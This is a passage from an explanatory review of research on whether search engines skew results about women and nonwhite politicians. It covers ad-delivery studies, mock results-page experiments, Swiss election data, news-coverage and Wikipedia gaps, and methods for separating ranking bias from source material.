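| Share of views that led to a click | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| Campaigns that received a quality score | 95% | 74% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 11% | 22% |

People rarely clicked on the advertisement, so whenever Google had enough data to score it, the score was low. Google reached that point sooner for white-associated names because people searched for them more. The advertisement therefore kept running twice as often beside Black-associated names. Neither users' clicks nor any intent to discriminate caused the difference, since the click rates were almost identical and the campaigns were the same for every name.

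Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate why this matters with a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people. If the system needs 100 views from each group before it rejects a bad advertisement, a third of the Black group will see it but only 3 per cent of the white group.

Their regressions suggest that search volume accounts for most of the 11-point gap in eligibility, though a small remainder is possible. The gap falls to about five points, and is no longer statistically significant, after adjusting for search volume and the number of times the advertisement appeared. Among 449 names with the same estimated search volume, it is about three points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Competition from other advertisers also explains some of the gap, but it remains significant after adjusting for the price of a place on the first page.

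The study measured how long an advertisement lasts, which is different from how often people see it. Over the six weeks, the advertisement appeared about seven times as often beside white-associated names as beside Black-associated names, but people searched for the white-associated names only about three times as often. By this rough comparison, a person searching for a white-associated name was more likely to see the advertisement. The comparison is uncertain because a few very common names have a large effect on the averages. If it is right, the disadvantage for Black-associated names appears only towards the end of the period.

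The mechanism could help explain why Sweeney found more advertisements beside Black-associated names on Google, but Lambrecht and Tucker used a single advertisement text, so they did not test why the wording differed. Slow learning could also affect wording if Google moved to a more popular neutral text sooner for white-associated names. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that other factors, such as deliberate advertiser policies, may also have contributed to Sweeney's results.

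This skew falls between user-driven and ranking skew. Users create the difference in search volume, but Google set the rule that the system needs the same amount of data for every name before it settles on a score. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could pool data across similar advertisements, so that a low score for an advertisement beside one name would also lower its score beside another.

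Neither study set out to examine politicians. Sweeney's list included a few, among them the Maryland state legislators Aisha Braveboy, whose name drew an arrest advertisement, and Jay Jacobs, whose name drew a neutral one. An arrest advertisement also appeared beside a campaign advertisement for Claire McCaskill, then running for the US Senate. Three cases are too few to show a pattern. Sweeney also found only two advertisements for the 16 most prominent names on her list, so people searching for a famous politician would probably have seen few of them, and local candidates were more exposed to them.

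The same mechanism might affect ordinary search results, where Google also has few clicks to learn from on rare queries. A poor result could then stay on the first page longer for a candidate with an unusual name. But fewer people share a rare name, so fewer of the results will be about somebody else. These two effects would work against each other for Black candidates with distinctive names, and nobody has measured either one.

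### How a race audit could work

An audit of the US House would avoid both objections that Rohrbach and colleagues raise. Members state their own race, so researchers would not need to guess it from photographs, and the chamber's racial makeup is public. Searching for members by name is also realistic. When Gleason and colleagues collected image searches from a sample of Americans, about 21,500 of the queries returned pictures of people. A deliberately broad filter classed roughly four in five of these as searches for a specific person or other named entity.

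The published files from the House audit could be used to study text results by race as well as by gender. The House has about 113 nonwhite and 322 white members. If their media source prominence varied as much as that of the Swiss candidates, comparing the two groups could reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points. For a single racial group of 50 members, the gap would need to be seven or eight points.

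The comparison would also have to adjust for party, because most nonwhite members are Democrats, and for seniority and search volume. Adjusting for search volume would also test Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. If a gap disappeared among members with similar search volumes, slow learning would be a plausible cause, though famous members also get more news coverage, which could be the cause instead.

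For pictures, Gleason and colleagues used the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which has ten shades from light to dark. They took the top 15 results for 220 queries on Google and Bing, detected the faces with software and had at least two paid workers rate each person. They gave more weight to results near the top. The most common shade was the second lightest, and about two-thirds of the people in Google's pictures had one of the three lightest shades.

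Gleason and colleagues excluded searches for named people, where the query largely determines the skin tone shown, so a researcher would have to adapt their method to study politicians. They also had no population figures for the skin tone scale and used its midpoint, 5.5, as the benchmark. In a country where most people are white, an accurate set of pictures would probably fall below that midpoint, so the comparison is weak evidence about bias.

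In searches for named politicians, each member's official portrait could be the benchmark. Suppose workers rate skin tone on a scale where higher numbers are darker, and give a member's portrait a 7 but Google's pictures of the same member an average of 6. The results would then show the member as lighter than the portrait does. If this happened more to Black members than lighting and chance could explain, it would be evidence of skew in the pictures, though some of the skew could come from which photographs news outlets publish. The workers would first have to check that each picture shows the right member, which would also measure how often the results contain the wrong person.

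Skin-tone ratings are less reliable than gender labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among Gleason and colleagues' workers was between 0.44 and 0.52 for skin tone and between 0.81 and 0.85 for gender. Workers with darker skin tended to give darker ratings. When the researchers reweighted the data to represent workers of all skin tones equally, the average rating for Google rose from 3.19 to 3.55. Having the same workers rate both the portrait and the search results would remove much of this problem, because each worker's tendency would affect both ratings.

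Such an audit would cover only sitting members. An audit of first-time candidates would be more likely to find slow learning or thin source material, but the researcher would have to ask the candidates how they describe their race or find a description in their campaign material.

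## Can skewed results change what voters believe or how they vote?

One very skewed page of image results can lower people's estimates of how many women sit in parliament, at least for a few minutes. The evidence on votes is weaker. Candidates' search results before the 2023 Swiss elections predicted how many votes they won, but well-known candidates tend to have both more news coverage and more votes.

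These effects could also skew later search results. If results showing few women led parties to nominate fewer of them, the web would contain less material about women for later results to draw on. A researcher would record this as source skew, even though earlier results had caused part of it. Users could add to the skew by clicking on the men they expect to see.

Rohrbach and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. In their account, it works mainly through strategic discrimination, in which unprejudiced people withhold support from a woman or a nonwhite candidate because they think other voters won't elect one. Their parliament study includes two experiments on one step of the cycle, from search results to beliefs.

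### Two experiments with mock results pages

In August 2023 the researchers recruited 304 people in the United States and 303 in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant looked for at least 20 seconds at a screenshot that imitated the first 11 results of a Google image search for the House of Representatives (in the US) or the House of Commons (in the UK). Two pictures showed the empty chamber and the institution's flag, and the other nine showed people. Half the participants saw equal numbers of women and men, and the rest saw one woman for every nine men. The pictures came from Swiss and Australian searches, so few participants would have recognised anyone.

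Participants estimated women's share of the chamber before and after seeing either a skewed or a balanced page. Afterwards, those who had seen the skewed page gave estimates 10.4 points lower in the US and 11.6 points lower in the UK than those who had seen the balanced one.

The skewed page caused only part of that difference. According to the regression tables in the supplement, it lowered people's estimates by about eight points, while the balanced page raised them by three or four. Participants' initial estimates were slightly too low, so the balanced page left the average almost exactly right, while the skewed page left it 10.9 points too low.

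In September 2023 Rohrbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with 781 Americans and varied race as well. Some participants saw a page with few nonwhite politicians, and others saw a page with few women and few nonwhite politicians. This time nobody gave an estimate beforehand, because a first guess might have influenced the later one. The table shows how many percentage points lower their estimates of each group's share of the House were than the estimates of people who saw a balanced page.

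| Page shown | Women | Nonwhite members | Nonwhite women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few women | −11.5 | −1.8 (not significant) | −5.4 |
| Few nonwhite politicians | −0.8 (not significant) | −7.7 | −5.3 |
| Few of either | −9.5 | −9.5 | −7.0 |

The article's text gives larger effects for nonwhite members, 10.6 and 12.5 points, but those figures are the lower ends of the confidence intervals in the supplement's table, and the researchers probably copied them by mistake. The race-skewed page therefore had an effect of about eight points, smaller than the gender-skewed page's effect on estimates of women.

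Participants mainly changed their estimates of the group that was underrepresented on the page they saw. A page with few women barely changed their estimates of nonwhite members, and a page with few nonwhite politicians barely changed their estimates of women. If the pages had only given a vague impression that politics is closed to outsiders, both estimates should have fallen.

Other experiments have found similar effects. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image results shifted people's ideas of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 per cent. Rohrbach and colleagues modelled their experiments on those in Vlasceanu and Amodio's *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, which used occupations that most Americans don't know, such as peruker (a wigmaker). After seeing a page with equal numbers of men and women, participants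 named a woman as the more likely member of the occupation in 58 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent after a page that was 90 per cent men. There too, most of the difference came from the balanced page, as the male-dominated page barely changed people's initial assumption that the worker was a man.

### Electability and feeling heard

Rohrbach and colleagues also asked participants how electable women are compared with men. They measured external efficacy by asking whether participants agreed that officials care what "people like me" think and that people like them have a say in government. In the September experiment, participants also rated the electoral chances of nonwhite members.

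The researchers used a mediation model to split the effect of the page into two parts. The indirect effect passes through people's estimate of a group's share. In the August experiment, the skewed page lowered that estimate by about 11 points, and each point of that drop was associated with a rating of women's electability about 0.015 lower, so the indirect effect was a drop of roughly 11 × 0.015, or 0.17, in the rating. The direct effect is the difference in ratings that remains between people who saw different pages but gave the same estimate.

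| Experiment and outcome | Scale | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: women's electability | −5 to +5 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| August: feeling heard | 1 to 5 | −0.19 | +0.25 |
| September: women's electability | 1 to 5 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| September: nonwhite members' electability | 1 to 5 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| September: feeling heard, few women shown | 1 to 5 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
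| September: feeling heard, few nonwhite politicians shown | 1 to 5 | −0.04 | +0.15 |

All the indirect effects are negative and statistically significant, but small. The largest effect on electability in August is less than 2 per cent of the length of the scale.

The indirect effects on feeling heard did not appear in every group. Republicans who saw a skewed page lowered their estimates as other participants did, but felt no less heard. The same was true of men who saw a page with few women. Among women, the effect was not significant for the two pages with few nonwhite politicians. These exceptions are tentative because the September sample included only about 210 Republicans, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.09 on a five-point scale.

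The direct effects are a bigger problem for the researchers' conclusion. In August, the direct effect on feeling heard was positive and outweighed the indirect one, for a total of +0.06, so people who saw the skewed page felt no less heard overall. The supplement reports a broader measure of women's chances, which averages the electability question with two similar ones. The supplement's text describes a significant fall in both countries, but its table shows no significant difference in either (p = 0.79 in the US and 0.10 in the UK). The skewed page also had no effect on the traits people wanted in leaders or on which political issues they thought important.

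The indirect effects also depend on an assumption the experiment could not test, that nothing the model leaves out affected both people's estimates of women's share and their ratings of women's chances. The experiment randomized which page people saw, but not the estimates they gave. Someone who thinks politics is open to everyone may both estimate a high share of women and rate women's chances highly, and the model would then attribute the effect of that optimism to the estimate. The model adjusts for age, gender, party, ideology and use of search engines, but not for general optimism about politics. Telling a random half of participants the true share of women would be a cleaner test, because it would partly randomize the estimates too.

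### From mock pages to real ones

Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were rather extreme. Their skewed pages showed 10 per cent women, whereas the audits found averages between 22.5 and 29 per cent.

The experiments can still give a rough idea of what a realistic skew would do. The two August pages differed by 40 points in their share of women, and estimates afterwards differed by about 11 points, or 0.28 points for each point of difference between the pages. If the relationship is linear, a page that falls six points short of women's share of seats, as the lower-chamber results did in 2024, would lower estimates by less than two points and women's perceived electability by about 0.03 on an 11-point scale. These effects would be too small to notice after one search, though they might build up over many.

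The timing also made a large effect more likely. Participants gave their estimates straight after viewing the page, in a survey that typically took four to six minutes, and the researchers did not contact them again. Some may have treated the page as a clue to the right answer. The samples leaned left, with 62 per cent of participants in September supporting the Democrats and 27 per cent the Republicans.

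### Search results and votes in Switzerland

Pradel and colleagues wrote that there was no conclusive evidence yet that search results affect voting decisions in Europe. But they cite experiments in which undecided voters came to favour politicians who ranked higher in search results, which is known as the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein and Li (2024) describe the usual design in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* and apply it to subjects such as fracking. People without strong views read short summaries of both sides, then spend up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine whose rankings the researchers control.

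The Swiss study, by contrast, uses real search results and real votes, but the researchers controlled neither. Rohrbach and colleagues tested how well the text and image results for candidates in the 2023 federal elections predicted each candidate's personal votes. They added the measures in stages to see how much each set improved the prediction.

| Share of the variation in votes explained | 1 October | 17 October |
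|---|---|---|
| Gender, party, list position and incumbency | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Added by text results | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Added by image results | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Everything, including differences between cantons | 42.9% | 41.6% |

Together, the search measures improve the model's ability to account for differences among nearly 6,000 candidates by 6 to 8 per cent. Most of those candidates had no chance of a seat. The researchers call the improvement substantial because a few percentage points often decide elections, but that comparison is misleading, because the figure does not mean that search results moved 6 to 8 per cent of the votes.

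Candidates with higher media source prominence, the rank-weighted share of news among their text results, received more votes. The coefficient is 0.27 for the first wave of searches and 0.37 for the second. The preprint's text gives 1.34 for the second wave, but its regression table lists that number as the coefficient for social media.

Because the model predicts the logarithm of votes, a coefficient of 0.27 means 31 per cent more votes for each one-unit rise in prominence. One unit appears to be the whole scale, from a page with no news to a page with only news. The gap between women and men was only three to four points out of 100, which corresponds to about 1 per cent fewer votes for women in either wave. These figures suggest a small effect, although the preprint says that such gaps "may have substantial electoral implications".

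The researchers also report that women benefited more from prominent news than men did, but this holds only for the first wave, where the difference between women's and men's coefficients was 1.37 (p = 0.003). By a rough calculation, the gap in news prominence would then reduce women's votes by about 4 per cent. In the second wave, closer to the election, the difference was 0.10 and not significant (p = 0.72). Because the advantage disappeared in just over two weeks, it is probably noise, or depends on something about the early campaign that the study did not measure.

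Overall, women received about 21 per cent more personal votes than men of the same party, canton, incumbency status and list position.

The image measures are harder to interpret. Candidates whose pictures showed more smiles and positive emotion won more votes, but so did those whose pictures showed more anger, fear, sadness or disgust. The researchers suggest that candidates have some freedom in how they present themselves. Alternatively, the scores for smiles, positive emotion and negative emotion may all rise when a candidate has more pictures that clearly show a face, which well-funded or well-known candidates are more likely to have. The share of women in the pictures did not predict votes, and women were not penalized more than men for showing negative emotion.

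### Why popular candidates may attract both coverage and votes

A long-serving mayor who runs for parliament will have many newspaper articles about her and many voters who know her name. Her search results would predict her votes even if nobody in the canton had ever searched for her. The Swiss searches took place before the vote, so the votes cannot have caused the search results, but her earlier popularity could have affected both.

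The model adjusts for incumbency, the most obvious form of this problem, since sitting members won about 18 times as many votes as other candidates. It does not adjust for local office, campaign spending or votes in earlier elections.

The other text measures also seem to reflect fame. Candidates whose results consisted largely of government pages won far fewer votes, and this link was much stronger, relative to its margin of error, than the one for news. Government pages include official election sites, which list every candidate, so when they dominate the results there is probably little else online about the person. Much of the 3.4 to 4.7 per cent that text results add may therefore simply reflect how well known each candidate was.

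Research on ordinary news coverage faces the same difficulty. In *Does media attention lead to personal electoral success?*, a study of candidates' personal votes in Belgium, Van Erkel, Van Aelst and Thijssen (2020) found that coverage over the long campaign predicted the success of top candidates, and concluded that journalists' choices about whom to cover affect election results. *Politicians in the news*, a study of the 2003 Belgian campaign, examines whether journalists choose whom to cover or follow the order in which parties rank their candidates. If they follow the parties, coverage and votes could both reflect decisions the parties made before the campaign.

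An experiment could remove this problem by showing randomly chosen voters different results for the same candidate. *Elections through the lens of Google?*, by Makhortykh, Rohrbach and colleagues, describes the Swiss project's plan for an experiment on how differences in search results affect people's evaluations of candidates. The preprint does not report the experiment itself.

### Do beliefs shape searches?

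For users to complete the cycle, their beliefs must also affect what they type or click. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that beliefs affect search terms on several subjects outside elections. They asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned in one direction, and the lean correlated weakly but consistently with the person's existing view (0.13 to 0.24).

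In further experiments, Leung and Urminsky had people search Google for opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had searched. When the researchers showed everyone the same results for caffeine and varied only the phrase they said had produced them, beliefs did not differ, so the differing results, rather than the phrases, had changed people's minds.

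In *Google, How Should I Vote?*, Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of Swiss voters how they would search for information before the March 2024 votes on retirement policy. They found no direct evidence that people looked for material that agreed with them, though the tone of the queries partly matched the expected result of the vote. The researchers suggest that retirement policy is less polarising than the subjects of earlier studies.

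A search for a politician's name leaves even less room for the searcher's beliefs, since it does not include "good" or "bad". People's beliefs about women in politics could still affect which candidates they look up, which words they add to the name and which links they click. The studies of search suggestions give some evidence about the added words, but their findings about gender contradict one another. Google's click records would show whether users favour men when men and women appear on the same page, but outside researchers do not have them.

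## Is the material on the web itself skewed?

Much of the material on the web is skewed, but the size of the skew depends on the country and the kind of material. In countries that elect their parliaments by proportional representation, the average woman in politics receives roughly 70 news stories for every 100 about the average man, while in the United States, Canada and Britain the difference is close to zero. Women candidates look happier than men even in the photographs they post themselves, which no search engine has selected. On Wikipedia, the known gaps between women and men in politics are mostly small and run in both directions.

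This is the best evidence that the sources themselves are skewed. If a search engine that treated them all alike would produce gaps like those in the audits, there would be less reason to suspect the ranking algorithm.

### How often journalists write about women

*Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* (Van der Pas and Aaldering, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It includes 70 comparisons of how often newspapers and television covered women and men in politics. Van der Pas and Aaldering calculated the average coverage per woman and per man, then each average's share of their sum. If the average woman appears in 8 stories and the average man in 12, the shares are 40 and 60 per cent, and the gap (women's share minus men's) is −20 percentage points.

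| Electoral system | Comparisons | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) | Stories per woman for every 100 per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality or majority | 48 | +0.2 (−4.2 to +4.6) | 100 |
| Proportional representation | 14 | −16.7 (−22.1 to −11.2) | 71 |
| All, including mixed systems | 70 | −3.6 (−8.8 to +1.5) | 93 |

The last column converts the gap into stories. The overall gap could be due to chance, but the gap under proportional representation could not. Van der Pas and Aaldering had expected a larger gap in plurality systems, where voters choose between individuals and a candidate's gender should matter more. The decade and the level of office made no clear difference. All the proportional systems in the data are European, so something else about Europe could explain the result.

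Thesen and Yildirim (2023), in *Electoral Systems and Gender Inequality in Political News*, compared news coverage of members of parliament in Britain, which elects one member per district, and Norway, which elects several. They counted the sentences that named each member, leaving out ministers and party leaders, in 3.2 million articles from six British and Norwegian news sources between 2000 and 2016. The average man appeared 1.4 times as often as the average woman in Britain and 1.8 times as often in Norway. When they adjusted for experience, speeches in parliament, party and other characteristics, the British gap disappeared, but Norwegian men still received 1.6 times as much coverage as women.

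The proposed explanation is that a British journalist who needs a comment from a particular district has only one member to call, while a Norwegian journalist can choose among several and may choose a man out of habit or because most of their contacts are men. The gap was nearly four times as large in Norway's biggest districts as in its smaller ones, which fits this account, although the difference was not statistically significant.

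The adjusted figures are the right ones for judging journalists, but they understate the skew in the material on the web, because a search engine indexes articles regardless of why they were written. British men in these data had served longer in parliament than women (11.9 years against 8.2), and that experience brought them more coverage, which Google would find even if every journalist had been fair.

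By a rough calculation from the published averages, women made up 38 per cent of the Norwegian members studied but received 25 per cent of the raw count of news mentions. In Britain they made up 21 per cent of the members but received 16 per cent of the mentions.

A gap in news coverage could explain the gap in the Swiss text results. Switzerland elects nearly all of its National Council by proportional representation, and about a third of the sources in Google's results for its candidates were news media. Suppose the web holds 10 news pages and 20 other pages about a man, and 7 news pages and 20 other pages about a woman. News then makes up 33 per cent of his pages and 26 per cent of hers. That seven-point gap is larger than the three to four points in the audit, so a neutral ranking could have produced the Swiss result. The comparison is loose, because the Swiss figure adjusts for party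 and incumbency, and most of the candidates were far more obscure than the politicians in the news studies.

By the same reasoning, news results for members of the US House should show little or no gender gap after accounting for experience. A gap there would be harder to attribute to press coverage.

### Who appears in political stories

Image searches for a parliament draw on everyone in the news about it. In the Global Media Monitoring Project, volunteers in 94 countries recorded who appeared in the news on 6 May 2025. Women were 24 per cent of the people in political stories on news websites and 22 per cent in newspapers and on radio and television (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, *Who Makes the News?*, 2025). Both figures are a little below women's share of parliamentary seats worldwide, about 27 per cent, but the people in these stories include officials, experts and voters as well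 as politicians.

However, women in the news were more likely than men to be pictured. In the project's data, 41 per cent of women and 34 per cent of men appeared in the multimedia parts of stories. If those rates held for political stories on news websites, women would be about 28 per cent of the people pictured, almost the same as their 28 to 29 per cent share of Google's image results for parliaments in August 2023. This comparison is not conclusive because it uses one day's news from a different year and a different set of countries, but it gives no sign that Google's selection lowered women's share in that audit.

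*Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding* (2024) reports that French political news from 2016 to 2022 mentioned men far more often than women, although women held 38 per cent of seats in parliament and half the posts in government. The gap barely changed over the period. The meta-analysis would predict equal coverage in France, which elects its National Assembly in single-member districts. But the French figures count all mentions, so a few very prominent men could account for much of the difference.

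### What the coverage contains

Women and men can receive equal numbers of stories that still differ in content. In the studies that Van der Pas and Aaldering reviewed, coverage of women politicians focused more on their appearance and personal life and was more negative about their chances of winning. There was also some evidence that journalists linked women and men to stereotypical issues and traits. About equal numbers of studies found that the tone of coverage favoured women, favoured men, or did not differ. In the French data, mentions of women were more favourable than mentions of men.

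An engine that ranked these articles without regard to gender would therefore show more material about a female politician's clothes or family than a male politician's. The Swiss text audit could not have detected this.

There is much less evidence on how the content of coverage differs by race. *Pictures from the primaries* (Brown, Grabe and colleagues, 2025) examined headlines and images in online news about Kamala Harris and Cory Booker, the two leading Black candidates in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. Conservative-leaning outlets were more likely than liberal-leaning ones to lead with negative headlines and emotionally expressive pictures. Less reliable outlets were more likely to cover subjects such as the candidates' agendas and polling.

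The study covered only two Black candidates, so it cannot show whether outlets treated white candidates differently. Conservative outlets might have been just as negative about Joe Biden. Brown and colleagues present their results as a point of comparison for later work.

Their findings do show that the choice of outlet changes what a voter sees. A results page that began with conservative outlets would tend to show more negative coverage of Harris than one that began with liberal outlets. Google makes that choice when it ranks the pages, so both the source material and the ranking affect the coverage voters see.

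Coverage can also carry stereotypes that journalists did not invent. According to NBC News' *Racism, sexism overshadow Harris coverage, report finds* (2020), the advocacy group Time's Up Now analysed coverage of Harris's nomination for vice-president and found at least one racist or sexist stereotype in a quarter of it. Most of these stereotypes came from articles that repeated Donald Trump's personal attacks on her. Even when an article quotes an insult to condemn it, a search engine can match a query to those words.

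### The photographs candidates choose

The clearest evidence that a skew exists before any search engine is involved comes from social media. Jungblut and Haim (2021), in *Visual Gender Stereotyping in Campaign Communication*, analysed pictures of the 13,811 candidates in the 2019 European Parliament election, from all 28 countries then in the European Union. They collected news photographs and pictures that the candidates had posted on Instagram and Twitter, then used Face++, a commercial face-analysis program, to assess whether the people in them looked happy.

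| Pictures from | Men who look happy | Women who look happy | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 18% | 29% | 1.84 (1.72 to 1.96) |
| Candidates' own accounts | 29% | 46% | 2.08 (1.90 to 2.26) |

The percentages come from the researchers' regression coefficients. The odds are the number of happy pictures divided by the number of other pictures, and the odds ratio compares women's odds with men's. Women and men both look happier in the pictures they post than in the news, and the gap between them is larger in the pictures they post.

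Jungblut and Haim suggest that women candidates may emphasise warmth deliberately, because voters like it and expect it of women. A woman can then show toughness in her words and warmth in her pictures. On this account, newspapers reproduce a difference that the candidates helped create, without exaggerating it.

Jungblut and Haim used Bing mainly to find press photographs, although Rohrbach and colleagues cite their work as a study of Bing image searches. They chose the two most-read news outlets in each country and took up to five images of each candidate from each outlet. A voter who typed the same name into Bing would have seen pictures from the whole web. The results therefore describe the press more than they describe Bing, although Bing did select the images from each outlet and might have preferred smiling ones. Bing played no part in choosing the candidates' own pictures.

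The smiling gap in Google's Swiss image results was 0.29 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, the odds ratios above correspond to gaps of about 0.34 in the news and 0.40 on candidates' own accounts. The source material was at least as skewed as Google's results, so the gap in those results could have arisen without Google adding to it. The two studies used different software in different years, so only the rough sizes are comparable. Software that recognises women's smiles more easily than men's could also inflate the gaps in both studies, though Jungblut and Haim's checks by human coders found no sign of this in Face++.

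The match is weaker for party. In Switzerland, Google's pictures showed more pleasant emotion for women on the right than for women on the left. Jungblut and Haim found no consistent difference in happiness between conservative and progressive women, in the news or on social media. They also found that men looked angry more often, but this result is unreliable because the program flagged only 635 of 79,500 images as angry and agreed poorly with human coders.

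Women were also scarcer in the news pictures. They made up 40 per cent of the candidates whose gender the researchers could identify, 38 per cent of the pictures from candidates' own accounts and 33 per cent of the news pictures. There were 3.7 news pictures per woman and 5.0 per man, a ratio of 73 to 100. That is close to the ratio of 71 to 100 in the meta-analysis for countries with proportional representation, the system European Union countries use to elect members of the European Parliament. Bing may have missed some photographs, and the limit of ten per candidate probably understates the advantage of the most famous candidates, most of whom may be men.

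### Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles often appear near the top of a search for a politician's name, so a gap on Wikipedia passes directly into the results. Women are the subject of about 17 per cent of biographies on English Wikipedia, according to *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025), though the share has grown steadily for 20 years. But that figure covers people from many eras and occupations, so it is weak evidence about present-day politicians.

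Members of a parliament are easier to study because there is a complete list of them. In *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences*, Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen (2018) checked which of 3,662 current and former members of the European Parliament had articles in 23 language editions. The typical woman had articles in five languages and the typical man in four. But the average was higher for men, at 6.4 compared with 5.9 for women, probably because a few very famous men have articles in almost every edition. Ten editions covered a larger proportion of the women than of the men, and the other thirteen did the reverse.

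Hollink and colleagues also looked for family details in Wikidata, a database that gathers facts from the different Wikipedia editions, and found no more for women than for men. They did not analyse the text of the articles, where Pradel found more personal detail about women in Germany's right-wing parties. Both results could be right, since a database entry records that someone has a spouse but not how much of the article is about the marriage.

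First-time candidates may face a larger gap. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) reports that Wikipedia editors nominate women's biographies for deletion sooner after their creation than men's, then take longer to agree to delete them. The study covers all biographies, not just politicians. Editors are more likely to dispute whether an unelected candidate deserves an article than whether a member of parliament does, so any such tendency would matter most for candidates. *Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia* (Krivaa and Coscia, 2024) also found a higher bar for women, but only among historical figures from 1750 to 1950.

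These gaps can change quickly. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write, describes a study of 5,825 biology professors at leading American research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia article until 2018, but 25 per cent more likely by 2024, and their articles tended to be longer. The data on politicians date from 2019 or earlier, and editors who have campaigned for more biographies of women may have changed those figures too.

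Pictures may be more skewed than text. *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"* (Bri and Bayer, 2024) summarises a study in *Nature* of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker". The study compared more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb with billions of words from the same platforms, and found that the images leaned further towards men. Google's ranking did not choose the pictures on Wikipedia or IMDb, so it cannot be the only cause. However, the categories are mostly kinds of people, and a search for a named politician works differently.

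### Missing words in captions

Material on the web can also skew search results through what it leaves out. In January 2019, people noticed that a Google image search for "white couples" returned many interracial couples, while "black couples" returned only Black couples. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019) quotes Danny Sullivan, a Google representative, explaining that people who post a picture of a white couple usually write just "couple", but tend to mention "white" when the couple is mixed. Google's image search depends heavily on words, he said, and "when we don't get the words, this can happen".

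The same could happen with politicians. Jungblut and Haim note from the meta-analysis that news stories mention a politician's gender more often when she is a woman. A caption might call a man "the mayor" and a woman "the town's first female mayor". A search for "female mayors" would then work well, but a search for "male mayors" would match few pages, some of which might be articles comparing men with women. A search for "white senators" could have the same problem if journalists seldom describe senators as white.

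This is only an analogy, because nobody appears to have counted such labels in captions of politicians. It also cannot explain the results of the large audits, because their queries contained no word for race or gender. Sullivan gave no figures to support his account.

Even if he was right, the missing words are only part of the cause, because Google decided how much weight to give to words. If it relied more on the picture and less on the caption, the same web pages could produce different results.

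### Why a skewed web does not clear the ranking

Skewed material on the web can skew search results, but evidence of it does not show whether ranking adds to the skew, reduces it or leaves it unchanged. Suppose that women make up 25 per cent of the people in photographs of the Norwegian parliament, in line with their share of mentions in the press. An image search that returned 25 per cent women would be passing on the skew in the press. One that returned 18 per cent would be adding to it, and one that returned 38 per cent would match the share of women in parliament only because the engine had favoured pictures of women.

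The studies of news coverage cannot show whether skewed search results come from the algorithm or the underlying web, because they do not measure what was available to the search engine. They include television broadcasts and printed articles that may never have reached the web, and they count articles that Google may have left out of its index or treated as duplicates.

A search engine can also add skew by preferring one kind of source. Van der Pas and Aaldering found that women's visibility was about 19 points lower in studies of television than in studies of newspapers, though they treat this as an indication, not a firm result. If broadcasters' websites have the same gap, an engine that ranked them above newspapers would show fewer women.

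## How can researchers tell ranking from source material?

To find out what a search engine adds, researchers have to measure both the material it could have shown and the results it did show. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) did this in *Quantifying Search Bias* for political searches on Twitter, where they could collect the tweets as well as the search results. Researchers cannot collect the equivalent material for Google, so they have relied on other designs that answer narrower questions.

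### Splitting results into source and ranking

Kulshrestha and colleagues start by giving every item, in their case a tweet, a score. They then calculate three quantities for each query:

- **input bias**, the plain average score of all the items that match the query;
- **output bias**, the average score of the results on the page, with higher-ranked results counting for more;
- **ranking bias**, which is output bias minus input bias.

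Input bias is what a user would see on average if the engine picked matching items at random. To calculate output bias, the researchers take the average score of the top result, the top two, the top three and so on down the page, then average those averages. On a page with five results, the first result has 46 per cent of the weight and the fifth has 4 per cent.

Suppose 40 per cent of all matching photographs show a woman and the rest show a man, and a page of five includes two women. Women's plain share of the page is also 40 per cent. But if the two women are in the last two places, the output figure is 13 per cent and the ranking bias is −27 points. If they are in the first two places, the figures are 71 per cent and +31 points.

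The Twitter study covered one week in December 2015, during the campaign for the US presidential nominations. The researchers searched for the names of 17 candidates and for eight phrases about the televised debates, and saved the top 20 results for each query every ten minutes. Over the same week, they used Twitter's data feed to collect 8.2 million tweets that contained the query words. They scored each tweet from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic) by its author's politics, which they estimated from the accounts the author followed.

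| Search on Twitter | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates (average of 3) | +0.38 | +0.14 | +0.52 |
| Republican candidates (average of 14) | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Bernie Sanders | +0.55 | +0.16 | +0.71 |
| Donald Trump | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Lindsey Graham | +0.07 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| Rick Santorum | +0.18 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

On average, tweets about both parties' candidates leaned Democratic, as Twitter's users did, and Twitter's ranking moved the results towards the candidate's own party. For Republican candidates, this shift was large enough to make the average result lean Republican. The contributions of source and ranking differed greatly between candidates. Most of the lean in the results for Sanders was already in the tweets, while the lean for Graham came entirely from the ranking. For Trump, the ranking moved results away from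 his party.

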